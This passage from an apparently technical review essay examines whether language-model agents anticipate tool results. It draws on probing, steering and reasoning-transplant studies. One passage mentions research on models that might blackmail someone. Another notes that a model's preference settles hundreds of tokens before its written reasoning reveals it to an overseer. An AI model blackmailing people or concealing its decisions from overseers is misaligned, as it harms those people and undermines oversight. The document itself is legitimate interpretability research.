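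The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is harder to drop. The procedure requires the agent to return to the same state and try the action again, perhaps hundreds of times. An agent that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a database can't do that. These are also the actions for which anticipation would be most useful.

The goals are also unlike ordinary work, where no user asks for a download to succeed at most six times out of ten. The proof needs only a small set of such goals, and Cifuentes simplifies them further, to choices between two chains, but even these are unusual. An investigator could put them to a language model in words. The model would then probably work out the success rate because answering requires it, so its answers would measure only its ability to simulate.

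Real agents also do well on most tasks and fail completely on some, so they don't meet a bound that must hold for every goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves a version that allows for this. The agent may violate the bound on fewer than half of tasks, and the recovered model covers only the actions the agent can carry out as intended. The chance of a large error then falls exponentially as the goals get deeper. This seems closer to how a language-model agent knows its tools, well in some places and not at all in others. But the proof assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, and an agent that misunderstands one tool will probably fail at every task that depends on it.

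Khetarpal and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated robot arm that moves blocks, in which they prompted a language model to predict the next state and searched over its predictions. These experiments show that the model can serve as a simulator, but they don't test whether a simulator is implicit in a language-model agent's own choices.

Even an agent that meets every condition may not know about rare results. If a command destroys data once in a thousand runs, then with *m* = 1,000 and δ = 0.5 the permitted error is 0.0014. This is larger than the 0.001 probability of data loss, so the agent could act as if the command never destroys data.

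### A model in the policy need not be a model in use

Even if the conditions hold and we can calculate from an agent's choices that the download succeeds 70% of the time, that doesn't show that the agent expects anything before it runs the download. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

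An agent that looks up its actions in a table can be competent without predicting their results. Suppose an engineer who knows all the probabilities works out the best action for every history and goal, and writes the answers in a huge table. An agent that only reads from this table is perfectly competent. The investigator would see it switch buttons at *k* = 7 and would correctly estimate *p* as 0.7. But the agent never predicts a download, because the engineer did the predicting when making the table. The number 0.7 isn't written in the table and can only be inferred from the pattern across its entries.

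Language models can't be tables of this kind, because the possible histories far outnumber their parameters. They have to reuse what they learn across situations, and knowledge of what actions do is efficient to reuse. This makes an internal model more likely, but they could instead reuse a large collection of rules of thumb.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret on a family of bets about the results of actions must have a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for different bets. The agent's internal state, and not just its behaviour, must therefore carry predictive information. But the tasks are themselves predictions, so this requirement is less surprising.

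The same language model can both choose actions and predict their results, abilities that Zhu describes as two conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations. This is a further reason for caution, because the model's weights can contain the knowledge behind its predictions without the model using it to choose actions. To find out whether the model does use it, researchers have to examine the computation that produces the action.

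### Lookahead in chess and Sokoban networks

Two studies from 2024 did this for game-playing networks, and they are still a useful standard for causal evidence. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examined the neural network in Leela Chess Zero without the search through possible moves that the program normally combines with it. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move in a single pass, and nothing in its design makes it consider later moves.

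The test used puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. A probe on the stronger network's hidden states could identify the best move two turns ahead (the player's own next move after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy in positions where that network rated a single line as best.

To test whether this information affected the network's choice, the researchers changed each position slightly so that the original best move no longer worked. They then copied the hidden state of one square from the changed position into the network's computation on the original. This made little difference for most squares, but it often sharply lowered the probability of the correct first move when the square was the one where the later move would land. The network also chose worse when they stopped one part of it from passing information from that square back to the first move's square.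 So the network was using information about a later move to choose the present one.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network of only 1.29 million parameters that had learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game. It solved more levels when they gave it extra steps to compute before moving, and on hard levels it sometimes walked in circles to get more computing steps. They trained linear probes to predict its future actions from its hidden state. When they used the probes to write a different plan into the hidden state, the network's later actions changed to match.

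Changing the decoded plan and seeing the moves change was essential, because decoding future moves alone can't separate a planner from a non-planner. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five moves of several Sokoban agents. For MuZero, an agent that explicitly searches through a learned model, access to its plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Access to hidden states helped only moderately for an agent of the same general design as the one Taufeeque and colleagues studied, but it also helped moderately for an agent that doesn't appear to plan at all. Hidden states may describe the board in a form that is easier for a predictor to learn from.

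These results show that a network can learn to look ahead without being designed to, but they are weaker evidence about tool use. Researchers mostly decoded the network's own future moves, which are plans rather than forecasts of results. In both games, the whole board is visible and the rules fix what each move does, so a plan largely determines the results. But a coding agent's plan to run tests doesn't determine whether they pass.

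The games also made the information easier to find. Both networks process the board square by square, so researchers knew where a future move was likely to be represented. An agent's expectation of an error message has no such fixed place among the thousands of tokens in its history.

Training probably also rewarded lookahead more strongly in the games. Neither network could try a move and take it back, and a single mistake could lose the game or ruin the level. A coding agent can often run the tests, read the failure and edit again, so it has less need to predict the result of an edit.

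## What can be read from an agent's hidden states before the result arrives?

Coding tasks have no equivalent of a board square to examine, so researchers collect hidden states from thousands of runs and train probes to predict a given outcome from them. If an agent forms an expectation about its next test run, a probe might detect it. But hidden states also carry information about much of the run's history, including the task's difficulty and the agent's progress, so a probe can predict the result even if the agent has no expectation about it.

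### Probing coding agents

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and includes several programming languages. Each model made up to ten attempts at each of 1,231 tasks, producing 22,714 runs in total, with a median length of 52 steps. The researchers saved the hidden states from five of the 40 layers at every fifth token the agents wrote, for a total of 22.4 million states.

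After every edit, they saved the program and tested it for four properties:

- whether it parses or compiles;
- whether it passes the benchmark's tests (full correctness);
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start (partial correctness);
- whether a test that passed at the start now fails (regression).

Each token takes its labels from the most recent edit, or from the original program if no edit has happened yet. For each property and layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe, which multiplies the 2,048 numbers in a hidden state by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability. They tested each probe on tasks it hadn't seen in training. The table shows the AUC at the best layer.

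| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

When retrained on shuffled labels, every probe scored about 0.50, so the original probes aren't simply fitting noise. But this control doesn't show what signal they detect, because a probe that had learned to recognise easy tasks would also fall to 0.50 if retrained this way.

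A probe's score at the first layer roughly indicates how much a shallow reading of the text can explain. For Qwen on SWE-bench Pro, the full-correctness probe scored 0.66 at the first layer and 0.83 at the best one, so it can read something from deeper layers that it can't read from the first. For Laguna on the same benchmark, the probe for whether the program compiles already scored 0.76 at the first layer, against 0.78 at the best. That probe may mostly detect the programming language, since some languages probably produce more compilation failures than others. Its score dropped to near chance when Silva and colleagues applied it to the other benchmark, where nearly all programs compile. The correctness probes transferred better, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.78.

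These scores are not yet evidence of anticipation. They concern the program as it stands, and at many of the tokens the agent has already run some tests and read the results, so a probe that reads "the tests passed" from the hidden state there is recovering a result the agent has already seen.

The way the labels work suggests an even simpler explanation. Each task starts with a program that fails some of the benchmark's tests, so every token before the first edit has the label "not correct". Suppose that half of all tokens come before the first edit, and that half of the remaining tokens belong to correct programs. (These shares are invented.) A probe that detects only whether the agent has edited anything will give all the correct cases a high score. It will give two thirds of the incorrect cases a low score and tie on the rest. Its AUC is

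2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 0.83

which happens to equal the best full-correctness score in the table, although this probe has no information about whether any edit was right. The real shares may be less favourable to it. Scores for tokens after the first edit alone would settle how much this matters, but the published figures pool the tokens from before and after it.

### Looking ahead 50 steps

To test for anticipation, Silva and colleagues trained new probes to predict the label that would apply *k* steps later, with *k* running from 0 to 50. They excluded the last 50 steps of every run so that each value of *k* used the same tokens. For full correctness, the best probes on Laguna-XS.2 scored approximately:

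| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The curves for Qwen have a similar shape. Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs up to about 25 steps before writing them. They call this range the "latent programming horizon" and compare it to the lookahead in chess and Sokoban networks.

The comparison overstates how much the hidden states reveal about the future, because a label stays the same until the next edit. The median run has two edits in about 52 steps, and 38% of runs have at most one. If the agent spends the next ten steps reading files, the label ten steps ahead is the same as the current one, so a probe can predict it without any information about the future.

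We can estimate how much of the curve this explains. Let *r*(*k*) be the chance that no edit falls within the next *k* steps, and suppose that each edit draws a new label independently of the old one. A probe that reads only the present label would then score

AUC(*k*) = 0.5 + *r*(*k*) · (AUC(0) − 0.5)

If *e* edits fall at random among *n* steps, *r*(*k*) is about (1 − *k*/*n*)^*e*. Laguna's median run has two edits in 55 steps on Verified and four in 56 on Pro, so *r*(25) is about 0.30 on Verified and 0.09 on Pro. With these values, the formula predicts an AUC of 0.58 on Verified and 0.53 on Pro.

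The observed score on Verified, 0.55, is no higher than the formula predicts, so persisting labels could explain that result entirely. The score on Pro, 0.65, is well above the prediction, and it is still 0.60 at 50 steps, where the formula gives almost exactly 0.50. The estimate is crude, since real edits come in clusters and an agent that has failed once at a task is likely to fail again. But the gap on Pro suggests that the hidden states contain something that predicts correctness across many edits. This could be a forecast of the agent's future programs or information about how hard the task is.

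A cleaner test would use only tokens where an edit comes between the hidden state and the label being predicted, and would compare only tokens with the same current label. The probe would then have to predict whether the edit changes the label.

Silva and colleagues also caution that "decodability is not causality". They leave it to future work to test whether pushing the hidden state along a probe's direction changes the agent's edits.

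### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, another group (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested the task-difficulty explanation on the same runs. They start with two tasks in Django, a web framework, that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's failure rate gets an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts, but exactly 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

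An AUC compares every failure with every success, so it can be split according to whether the two runs come from the same task:

AUC(pooled) = *w* · AUC(within tasks) + (1 − *w*) · AUC(across tasks)

Here *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task. For Laguna's runs on SWE-bench Verified, *w* is 0.00068, so the pooled score barely measures whether a predictor can separate a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

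Testing probes on unseen tasks, as Silva and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because a probe can learn general signs of difficulty that also appear in new tasks. Even the problem statement contains such signs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that uses only this text to estimate whether an agent will solve a task, and it reaches an AUC of 0.786 on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With further information about the task, the AUC rises to 0.841.

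They then replayed the recorded runs of both models up to turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, took the hidden state at the last token the agent had written, and trained probes to predict whether the run would succeed. Among attempts at the same task, the probes' average AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. One Qwen setting reached 0.551, and no Laguna setting differed reliably from chance. The 142 usable Laguna tasks were enough to detect a within-task AUC of about 0.554, so a weak signal may exist, but a strong one is very unlikely.

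The same hidden states revealed the repository and the length of the run almost perfectly. A baseline using only three measures of how long the run had lasted beat the best Laguna probe on the pooled score at all four turns. Within tasks, the baseline also scored about 0.50.

These results make task difficulty a good explanation for the long flat tail of the lookahead curve, but they don't refute everything in the earlier study, because the two studies' probes predicted different things. Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the program a given number of steps ahead. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome of the run from its first ten turns, when many agents are probably still reading the code. An agent could anticipate at turn 30 whether the edit it has just written will pass, even if it had no idea at turn five whether it would eventually succeed. A predictor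 that used visible features of Laguna's and Qwen's runs, such as message lengths and error counts, was near chance early but reached a within-task AUC of 0.656 with the full run, by which point the agent has usually seen its test results.

### Forecasts of the agent's own conduct

Some of the highest probe scores in research on tool use come from predicting something about the agent itself, namely whether it needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, with tasks ranging from "20 + 20" to multiplication with trillion-scale numbers, and from the capital of France to facts about invented entities. They labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A probe on the hidden states at the prompt's last token predicted this label with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

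The probe scored between 0.83 and 0.96 within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, so it does more than tell the levels apart. But someone who saw only the question could often make the same judgement, because a product of two enormous numbers looks hard. The probe also detects something about the model's own competence, and hidden states can indicate that the model will fail at a calculation without encoding any particular answer expected from the calculator.

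The models also mostly failed to act on this information, even though a linear probe could read it from their hidden states. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls. When the researchers began the model's reply with a sentence stating the probe's reading, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", tool calls across all tasks fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

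Probes of the hidden states can also predict whether the model is about to call a tool, needed or not. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a correlation of at least 0.4 between the probe's predictions and the model's actions (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) across most layers and token positions in nearly every model tested. The signal was clearest in the late layers and just before the model began its answer, as one would expect if the decision forms gradually.

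There is good causal evidence that part of an agent's hidden state controls whether it calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference between the two hidden states at layer 24 over 300 pairs. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden state for new "discuss" prompts made the model start a tool call every time, and subtracting it for "write" prompts prevented every call. In the middle of long customer-service tasks with 16 or more tools, adding the same vector turned 70% of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it suppressed 37% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%. However, the vector carries no evident information about what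 the tool will return.

The next tool's name is available early too. In the *SPORK* experiment described earlier, the forced early call named the right tool in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark, though a high figure may mean little where most calls go to the same search tool. The call's arguments took much longer to settle. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, the forced call had exactly the right arguments only 7.6% of the time at the start of the reasoning, 61.0% after four fifths of it, and 97.5% at the end. Before the reasoning, an agent may represent that it will search, but usually not what it will search for, so it can hardly forecast particular search results that early.

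*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) comes a little closer to testing whether agents anticipate consequences, using a probe that classifies the next action as low, medium or high risk before the agent takes it. But the probe could get the risk right just by detecting which kind of action is coming, since deleting files is riskier than listing them regardless of the result on a particular occasion.

### Plans in a grid world

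Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, trained a small network to predict an agent's next ten moves from three hidden states. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, saw a complete map of a small grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The network predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use an early guess to work out a later one.

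The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time from hidden states taken before the model began to reason and 66.5% of the time from those taken after the reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy fell steeply for longer sequences. The decoder got five moves in a row right at most 7.3% of the time, using the states from before the reasoning.

Random guessing gets five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline here. Paths in a grid often run straight for several squares, so a decoder that finds the general direction of the goal and predicts the same move each time will do much better than chance. The hidden states do contain roughly this information, since a separate probe located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average. Arghal and colleagues argue that their decoder isn't working out the route itself, because a larger decoder did no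 better than a medium-sized one. This makes it unlikely that the decoder computes a full route, but it could still be applying a simple rule such as "keep heading for the goal".

After reasoning, the accuracy of a map decoded from the hidden states also fell, from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to decode. The model seems to keep less information about its surroundings available once it has chosen a move. To compare its expectations with the result, an agent would instead need to keep a representation of the expected next state.

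The researchers replaced hidden states to test whether they affect the agent's moves. Replacing a single layer at the probed tokens had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced all layers at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. The plan decoded at the probed tokens may therefore be a by-product. As in chess and Sokoban, even a real plan would be weak evidence that the agent forecasts results.

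### What the goal needs and what prediction needs

A hidden state can be useful for choosing actions while leaving out what the actions would bring about. Li, Cao and Cheung, in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), made this difference measurable. They borrowed from reinforcement learning the idea of a state abstraction, which treats different states as the same if they agree in the respects that matter. There are several standards for what matters:

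- *For prediction*, two states count as the same only if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to the same next abstract states with the same probabilities.
- *For value*, it is enough that every action has the same value in both, meaning the total reward the agent could still collect after taking it.
- *For choice*, it is enough that the best action is the same.

Each standard requires a model to keep less information than the one above it. In the test, an agent must move objects between containers in a row, for example a beer from a basket to a crate. A model has to track where every object is to predict what any action would do, but it can act well knowing only which object to handle next and in which direction to find it.

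In one study, researchers trained two-layer probes on several models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3, to recover information that serves the goal and information needed only for prediction. Before fine-tuning, most of the models failed at nearly every task. After fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 88% of the tasks in the main version, and Mistral solved 92%. In the models that did the task well, the probes were better at recovering the information that serves the goal.

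This is evidence that a model can become competent by keeping track of what to do next while losing track of the rest of the world. It fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, that training on actions alone soon stops helping a model predict terminal output. However, the models are old and small by current standards. The task also gave them little reason to predict, because nothing unexpected happened and the full starting situation remained available in the prompt.

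The study also shows a weakness in the probes for coding agents. The agent's goal requires the program to pass the benchmark's tests, so an agent that tracked only how well the task was going would still carry information about whether the program passes. Butz and colleagues would call this payoff anticipation. To detect state anticipation, a probe should target something that differs between results of equal value, such as which of two tests fails or what error is reported. Of the four properties, the regression label comes closest because it concerns side effects, but it too records only whether something went wrong.

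Li, Cao and Cheung apply the same reasoning to a model trained to write legal moves in the game Othello. Most of the board can be worked out from the list of legal moves, so researchers could decode it even from a model that keeps only what it needs to choose a move. Earlier researchers did decode the board from the Othello model, but this doesn't establish that it had learned a general model of the game, as many took it to suggest.

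### How far ahead do language models plan in general?

Research on ordinary text suggests that hidden states carry long-range information when a task demands it and little otherwise. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to predict the word a model would write several tokens later. On general text, accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. An agent's tool result is often hundreds of tokens away when the agent starts to reason, but the comparison is loose because predicting pass or fail is much easier than predicting an exact word.

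The same method worked far better on rhyming couplets. Probes on the largest model in each family could often predict the final word of the second line from the hidden state at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Ma and Rui then replaced this hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, although the probes had found the information at the line break in those models too. These models instead used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. Wu and colleagues call such unused information "breadcrumbs".

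Three models held similar information in the same place, but only one used it there. This is a strong reason not to assume that a forecast decoded from an agent's hidden states guides the agent, even when the probe has passed every statistical check.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses groups of hidden states into a small set of codes and measures how much information the codes for the text so far share with the codes for later text. It doesn't use probes, partly because a trained probe can add abilities of its own. The planning horizon was longer for tasks that required it, such as finding a path, and close to the next token where local grammar was enough. The hidden states also kept information about correct answers the model didn't give. An agent that compares options would need something like this, since it has to represent the results of actions it won't take. But the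 alternatives in this study were other text the model could write, and no environment returned results.

### Decoding the response itself

A more direct test would take the hidden state after an agent has written a tool call, but before the call runs, and try to decode what the tool will return. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It trained linear probes on the last token of tool calls by 18 models to predict whether the call was correct. Most probes scored above 0.80, and the average was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. The probes also detected kinds of error that were missing from their training data, usually with an AUC above 0.75, which suggests a fairly general signal that something is wrong with a call.

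The baseline was how low a probability the model had assigned to its own words. It scored 0.62 on average for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones, so the probes capture something beyond this measure of the model's uncertainty. However, no tools were run. A checking program compared each call with a reference answer, and many calls it marked wrong would have returned a normal response. For example, if a user asks for the weather in Vienna and the agent requests it for Venice, the weather service will still return a result. The probes were therefore trained to detect the agent's mistakes, which are often, but not always, a sign of what a tool will return.

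No published study appears to have decoded a tool's response before execution and compared the result with a baseline that uses only the text. *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), which probes for the capabilities a request requires, describes earlier probing work on tool use as mainly about the decision to call a tool or the detection of failures.

The experiment would work best on identical calls that return different results. Coding agents produce many of these because they rerun the same test command after each edit. A probe that compares different commands may learn only that some kinds of command fail more often than others. If it has to rank two runs of the same command on the same task, it can't use the command's wording or the task's difficulty. The difference must lie in the history, for example in a variable name the agent mistyped three steps earlier.

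A probe could still succeed by detecting that the agent is about to finish, so researchers would need to compare it with a predictor given only the number of steps and edits so far. A better test would be to take a recorded run that is about to execute its tests, change one character in the last edit so that the code is wrong (say, "<" to "<="), and run the model on the altered history. The task, the command and the number of steps would stay the same, and running the tests on both versions of the code would give the true results. If the probe's prediction changed with the character, the model would have computed something about what its edit does.

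The text-only baseline needs some care as well. A model computes its hidden state *H* from the text *X* in its history and nothing else, so *H* can't contain more information about the observation *O* than the text does:

I(*H*; *O*) ≤ I(*X*; *O*)

Here I denotes mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A powerful enough predictor given the same text could therefore always match the probe. A fairer comparison is with weaker predictors, such as a classifier that counts words in the history, a probe on the model's first layer, or a much smaller language model. If a linear probe on the agent's middle layers beat all of these, the agent's model would have done some of the computation needed to predict the result before it arrived.

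It also matters when researchers read the hidden state. A forecast at the last token of the call could only help the agent notice a surprising result. To guide the choice of call, forecasts would have to appear earlier and cover more than one option.

Much of the material for this experiment already exists. Silva and colleagues have published their runs, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could replay the exact tokens through the original models. The runs include the commands the agents executed and the output they read, so researchers could relabel them with the result of each test command instead of the state of the program.

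## Do stated predictions and decoded beliefs determine the action?

An agent may state a forecast, or encode one in its hidden states, and still choose its action without using it. Two studies from October 2026 tested this by changing agents' reasoning and hidden states and checking whether their actions changed too. Both used small artificial worlds where the right action is always known. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses a grid with walls and a locked door, and *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a file system whose locks keep changing.

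### The belief-action gap

The agent in the grid is gpt-oss-20b, the open model that Arghal and colleagues also studied. At every step it sees a complete map of a 9-by-9 grid. It has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. If it moves into a wall or the locked door, it stays where it is. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions. They also made the model choose a move from each prompt without reasoning, to compare with the moves it chose after reasoning.

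To calculate the gap, they needed the agent's beliefs and its preferences. The belief *q*(*s*) is the probability that probes on the hidden states give to each state *s*, meaning the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The value *g*(*s*) says how much the agent seems to want to be in a state. The researchers inferred it from the agent's own moves, by fitting *g* so that the agent tended to move into states with high values. If action *a* leads from *s* to the state T(*s*, *a*), the belief-action gap is

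R = max over *a′* of E[*g*(T(*s*, *a′*))] − E[*g*(T(*s*, *a*))]

Here *a* is the move the agent made, and E is the average over possible states, weighted by *q*. R is zero if the agent made the best move according to its decoded beliefs and inferred values.

In an invented example, the probes give a probability of 0.75 that the agent is on square A and 0.25 that it is on square B. The entries are the values of the states that each move leads to:

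| Move | From A | From B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent moves right, R is 3 − 1 = 2. The researchers also calculate I, the amount the agent would gain by knowing exactly where it is. With that knowledge, it could go up from A and right from B, for an average of 3.25, so I is 3.25 − 3 = 0.25.

These are the study's averages, together with how well the probes located the agent in states they hadn't seen in training:

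| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Gain from knowing the exact state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe finds the exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one square off | 95.5% | 60.8% |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fit its decoded beliefs better, even though the probes decoded its location less accurately. Arghal and colleagues saw a similar loss of map information in the same model.

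But the vaguer beliefs alone could also have lowered R. Suppose the probes in the example became less certain and gave each square a probability of 0.5. The average for moving up would fall to 2, so R for the same move to the right would fall from 2 to 1, and the value of I would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. Both numbers would change in the same direction as in the study, even though the agent made the same move. The researchers also fitted *g* separately for the two conditions. The version for choices without reasoning predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, while the version for choices after reasoning predicted 45.2%. The fall in R is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes the agent follow its beliefs more closely.

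Three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall show a gap between prediction and action more directly. When the researchers showed the model the same map and asked about the neighbouring squares, it correctly answered that the direction it had chosen was blocked, so it could have foreseen that the move would fail. Three cases are very few, and the researchers caution that a separate question may elicit information that the model didn't use when it chose.

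*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar failure in a model that chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Before choosing, the model wrote out a score for each option, calculated from the option's average payoff so far and a bonus for options it had rarely tried. These scores are close to stated forecasts of how good each option will be. The written calculations were correct 89% of the time, but the model often failed to act on them.

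### When the agent settles on a move

The grid researchers tracked how decisions formed by cutting the reasoning for 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each and making the model choose a move at every cut. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They define commitment as the first cut after which the preferred move never changes, and it typically came about halfway through the reasoning.

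In 753 of these decisions, the researchers could also identify the sentence that committed to the final move. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one case (99.87%), by a median of 523 tokens. An overseer reading the text as it was generated would usually have learned of the choice hundreds of tokens after the preference had settled.

The model had not necessarily decided before it started to write. Its preferred move changed six times on average before commitment, and in 63% of decisions the text had already mentioned a candidate move by the time the preference settled. The measure also places the text's commitment late, because a sentence counts only if it presents the final move as a conclusion and no later sentence mentions a different one.

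When the model's preferred move changed, its answers about the grid rarely changed too. At each point, the model answered six questions: whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Across 682 changes of preferred move, an answer switched between correct and incorrect only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

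These questions may not have captured why the model changed its move. When the whole grid is visible, an agent has little reason to revise its view of the neighbouring squares. It more plausibly changes its move after tracing a route and finding a dead end, which is closer to a forecast.

### Changing the text or the hidden states

To test whether the reasoning affects the move, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. It gave that reasoning's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original decision's move only 0.13 to 0.17. The result was similar whether they transplanted a tenth, half or nine tenths of the reasoning. The strong effect of the shortest transplants is surprising, because the model was far less sure of its eventual move a tenth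 of the way through its ordinary reasoning, so the decisions in this test may not be typical.

Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct often changed its move. The model switched to its second choice every time when the move it eventually made without the sentence had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95.

The effect may be this strong partly because the model had to answer immediately. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited the reasoning of models in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, then let them continue reasoning. Inserted sentences that were handwritten or came from other contexts or other models had almost no effect. The models often ignored them or quickly returned to their previous line of thought. Alternative sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger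 effects, and replacing some sentences this way eliminated the behaviour completely. So when an edit has no effect, the inserted text may not have fit, even if the original sentence mattered.

Editing hidden states worked much less well in the grid study. The edits targeted up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a classifier predicted fairly well how decided the model was (a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used length). Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole hidden state at these tokens with one from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

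The comparison between text and hidden states is uneven. A transplant could replace more than a thousand tokens of reasoning, while the hidden-state edits covered at most 12 tokens, and the model could still read the rest of its original reasoning. The classifier also detected how decided the model was, but not which move it had decided on. Hidden states must matter in some form, because text can affect the next action only through the hidden states the model computes from it.

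In a simpler task, editing the hidden state did control what agents do. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave agents a list of three items and a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam. The agents had to reply in one line, either by acting or by asking a question. The study covers five models that often asked needless questions when only one item fitted the request. At the last token of the prompt, they found a direction in the hidden state that distinguished asking from acting. Moving the hidden state along this direction made the models act in 72% to 100% of new cases in which they would otherwise have asked.

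These edits pushed the hidden state well beyond its usual value for acting. A milder edit, which only moved it to that value, worked in 12% to 20% of cases for four of the models and in 75% for the fifth. Edits in random directions almost never changed the action, but the researchers tested only the milder edit in those directions.

Zavattari and colleagues also decoded whether each model took the request to be ambiguous. In four of the five models, the hidden states represented the request as clear even when the model went on to ask for clarification. In two of these four models, they then changed this belief. Making the request seem even clearer removed at most one of 74 questions in one model and none of 76 in the other. Making clear requests seem ambiguous produced one needless question in 25 attempts across the two models. The decoded beliefs therefore had almost no effect on the models'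 actions, while the decoded decision had a large effect.

A similar mismatch between judgement and action appears in tool use. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* examined cases in which a model called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one. In most of them, the model's hidden states contained the right judgement about whether it needed the tool, and the error arose in turning that judgement into action.

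### Keeping track of changing locks

In the file-lock task, an agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive and leave locked files alone. It first sees a list of which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, it gets a message that a file's lock has been toggled. The message doesn't include the file's new state, but the agent can always work it out from the original list and the later events. Trying to move a locked file breaks the rules and fails, so an agent that correctly anticipated the result would have two reasons not to try.

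Mouseli and Moayedi count a violation when the agent tries to move or delete a locked file. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts were violations. With reasoning, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of the agent's earlier reasoning remained in its context. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Most of this benefit came from reasoning written just before the command. Earlier notes helped an agent that didn't reason afresh, but they could also mislead it. In one test, a note correctly listed a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. With notes but no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it did so in 21 cases.

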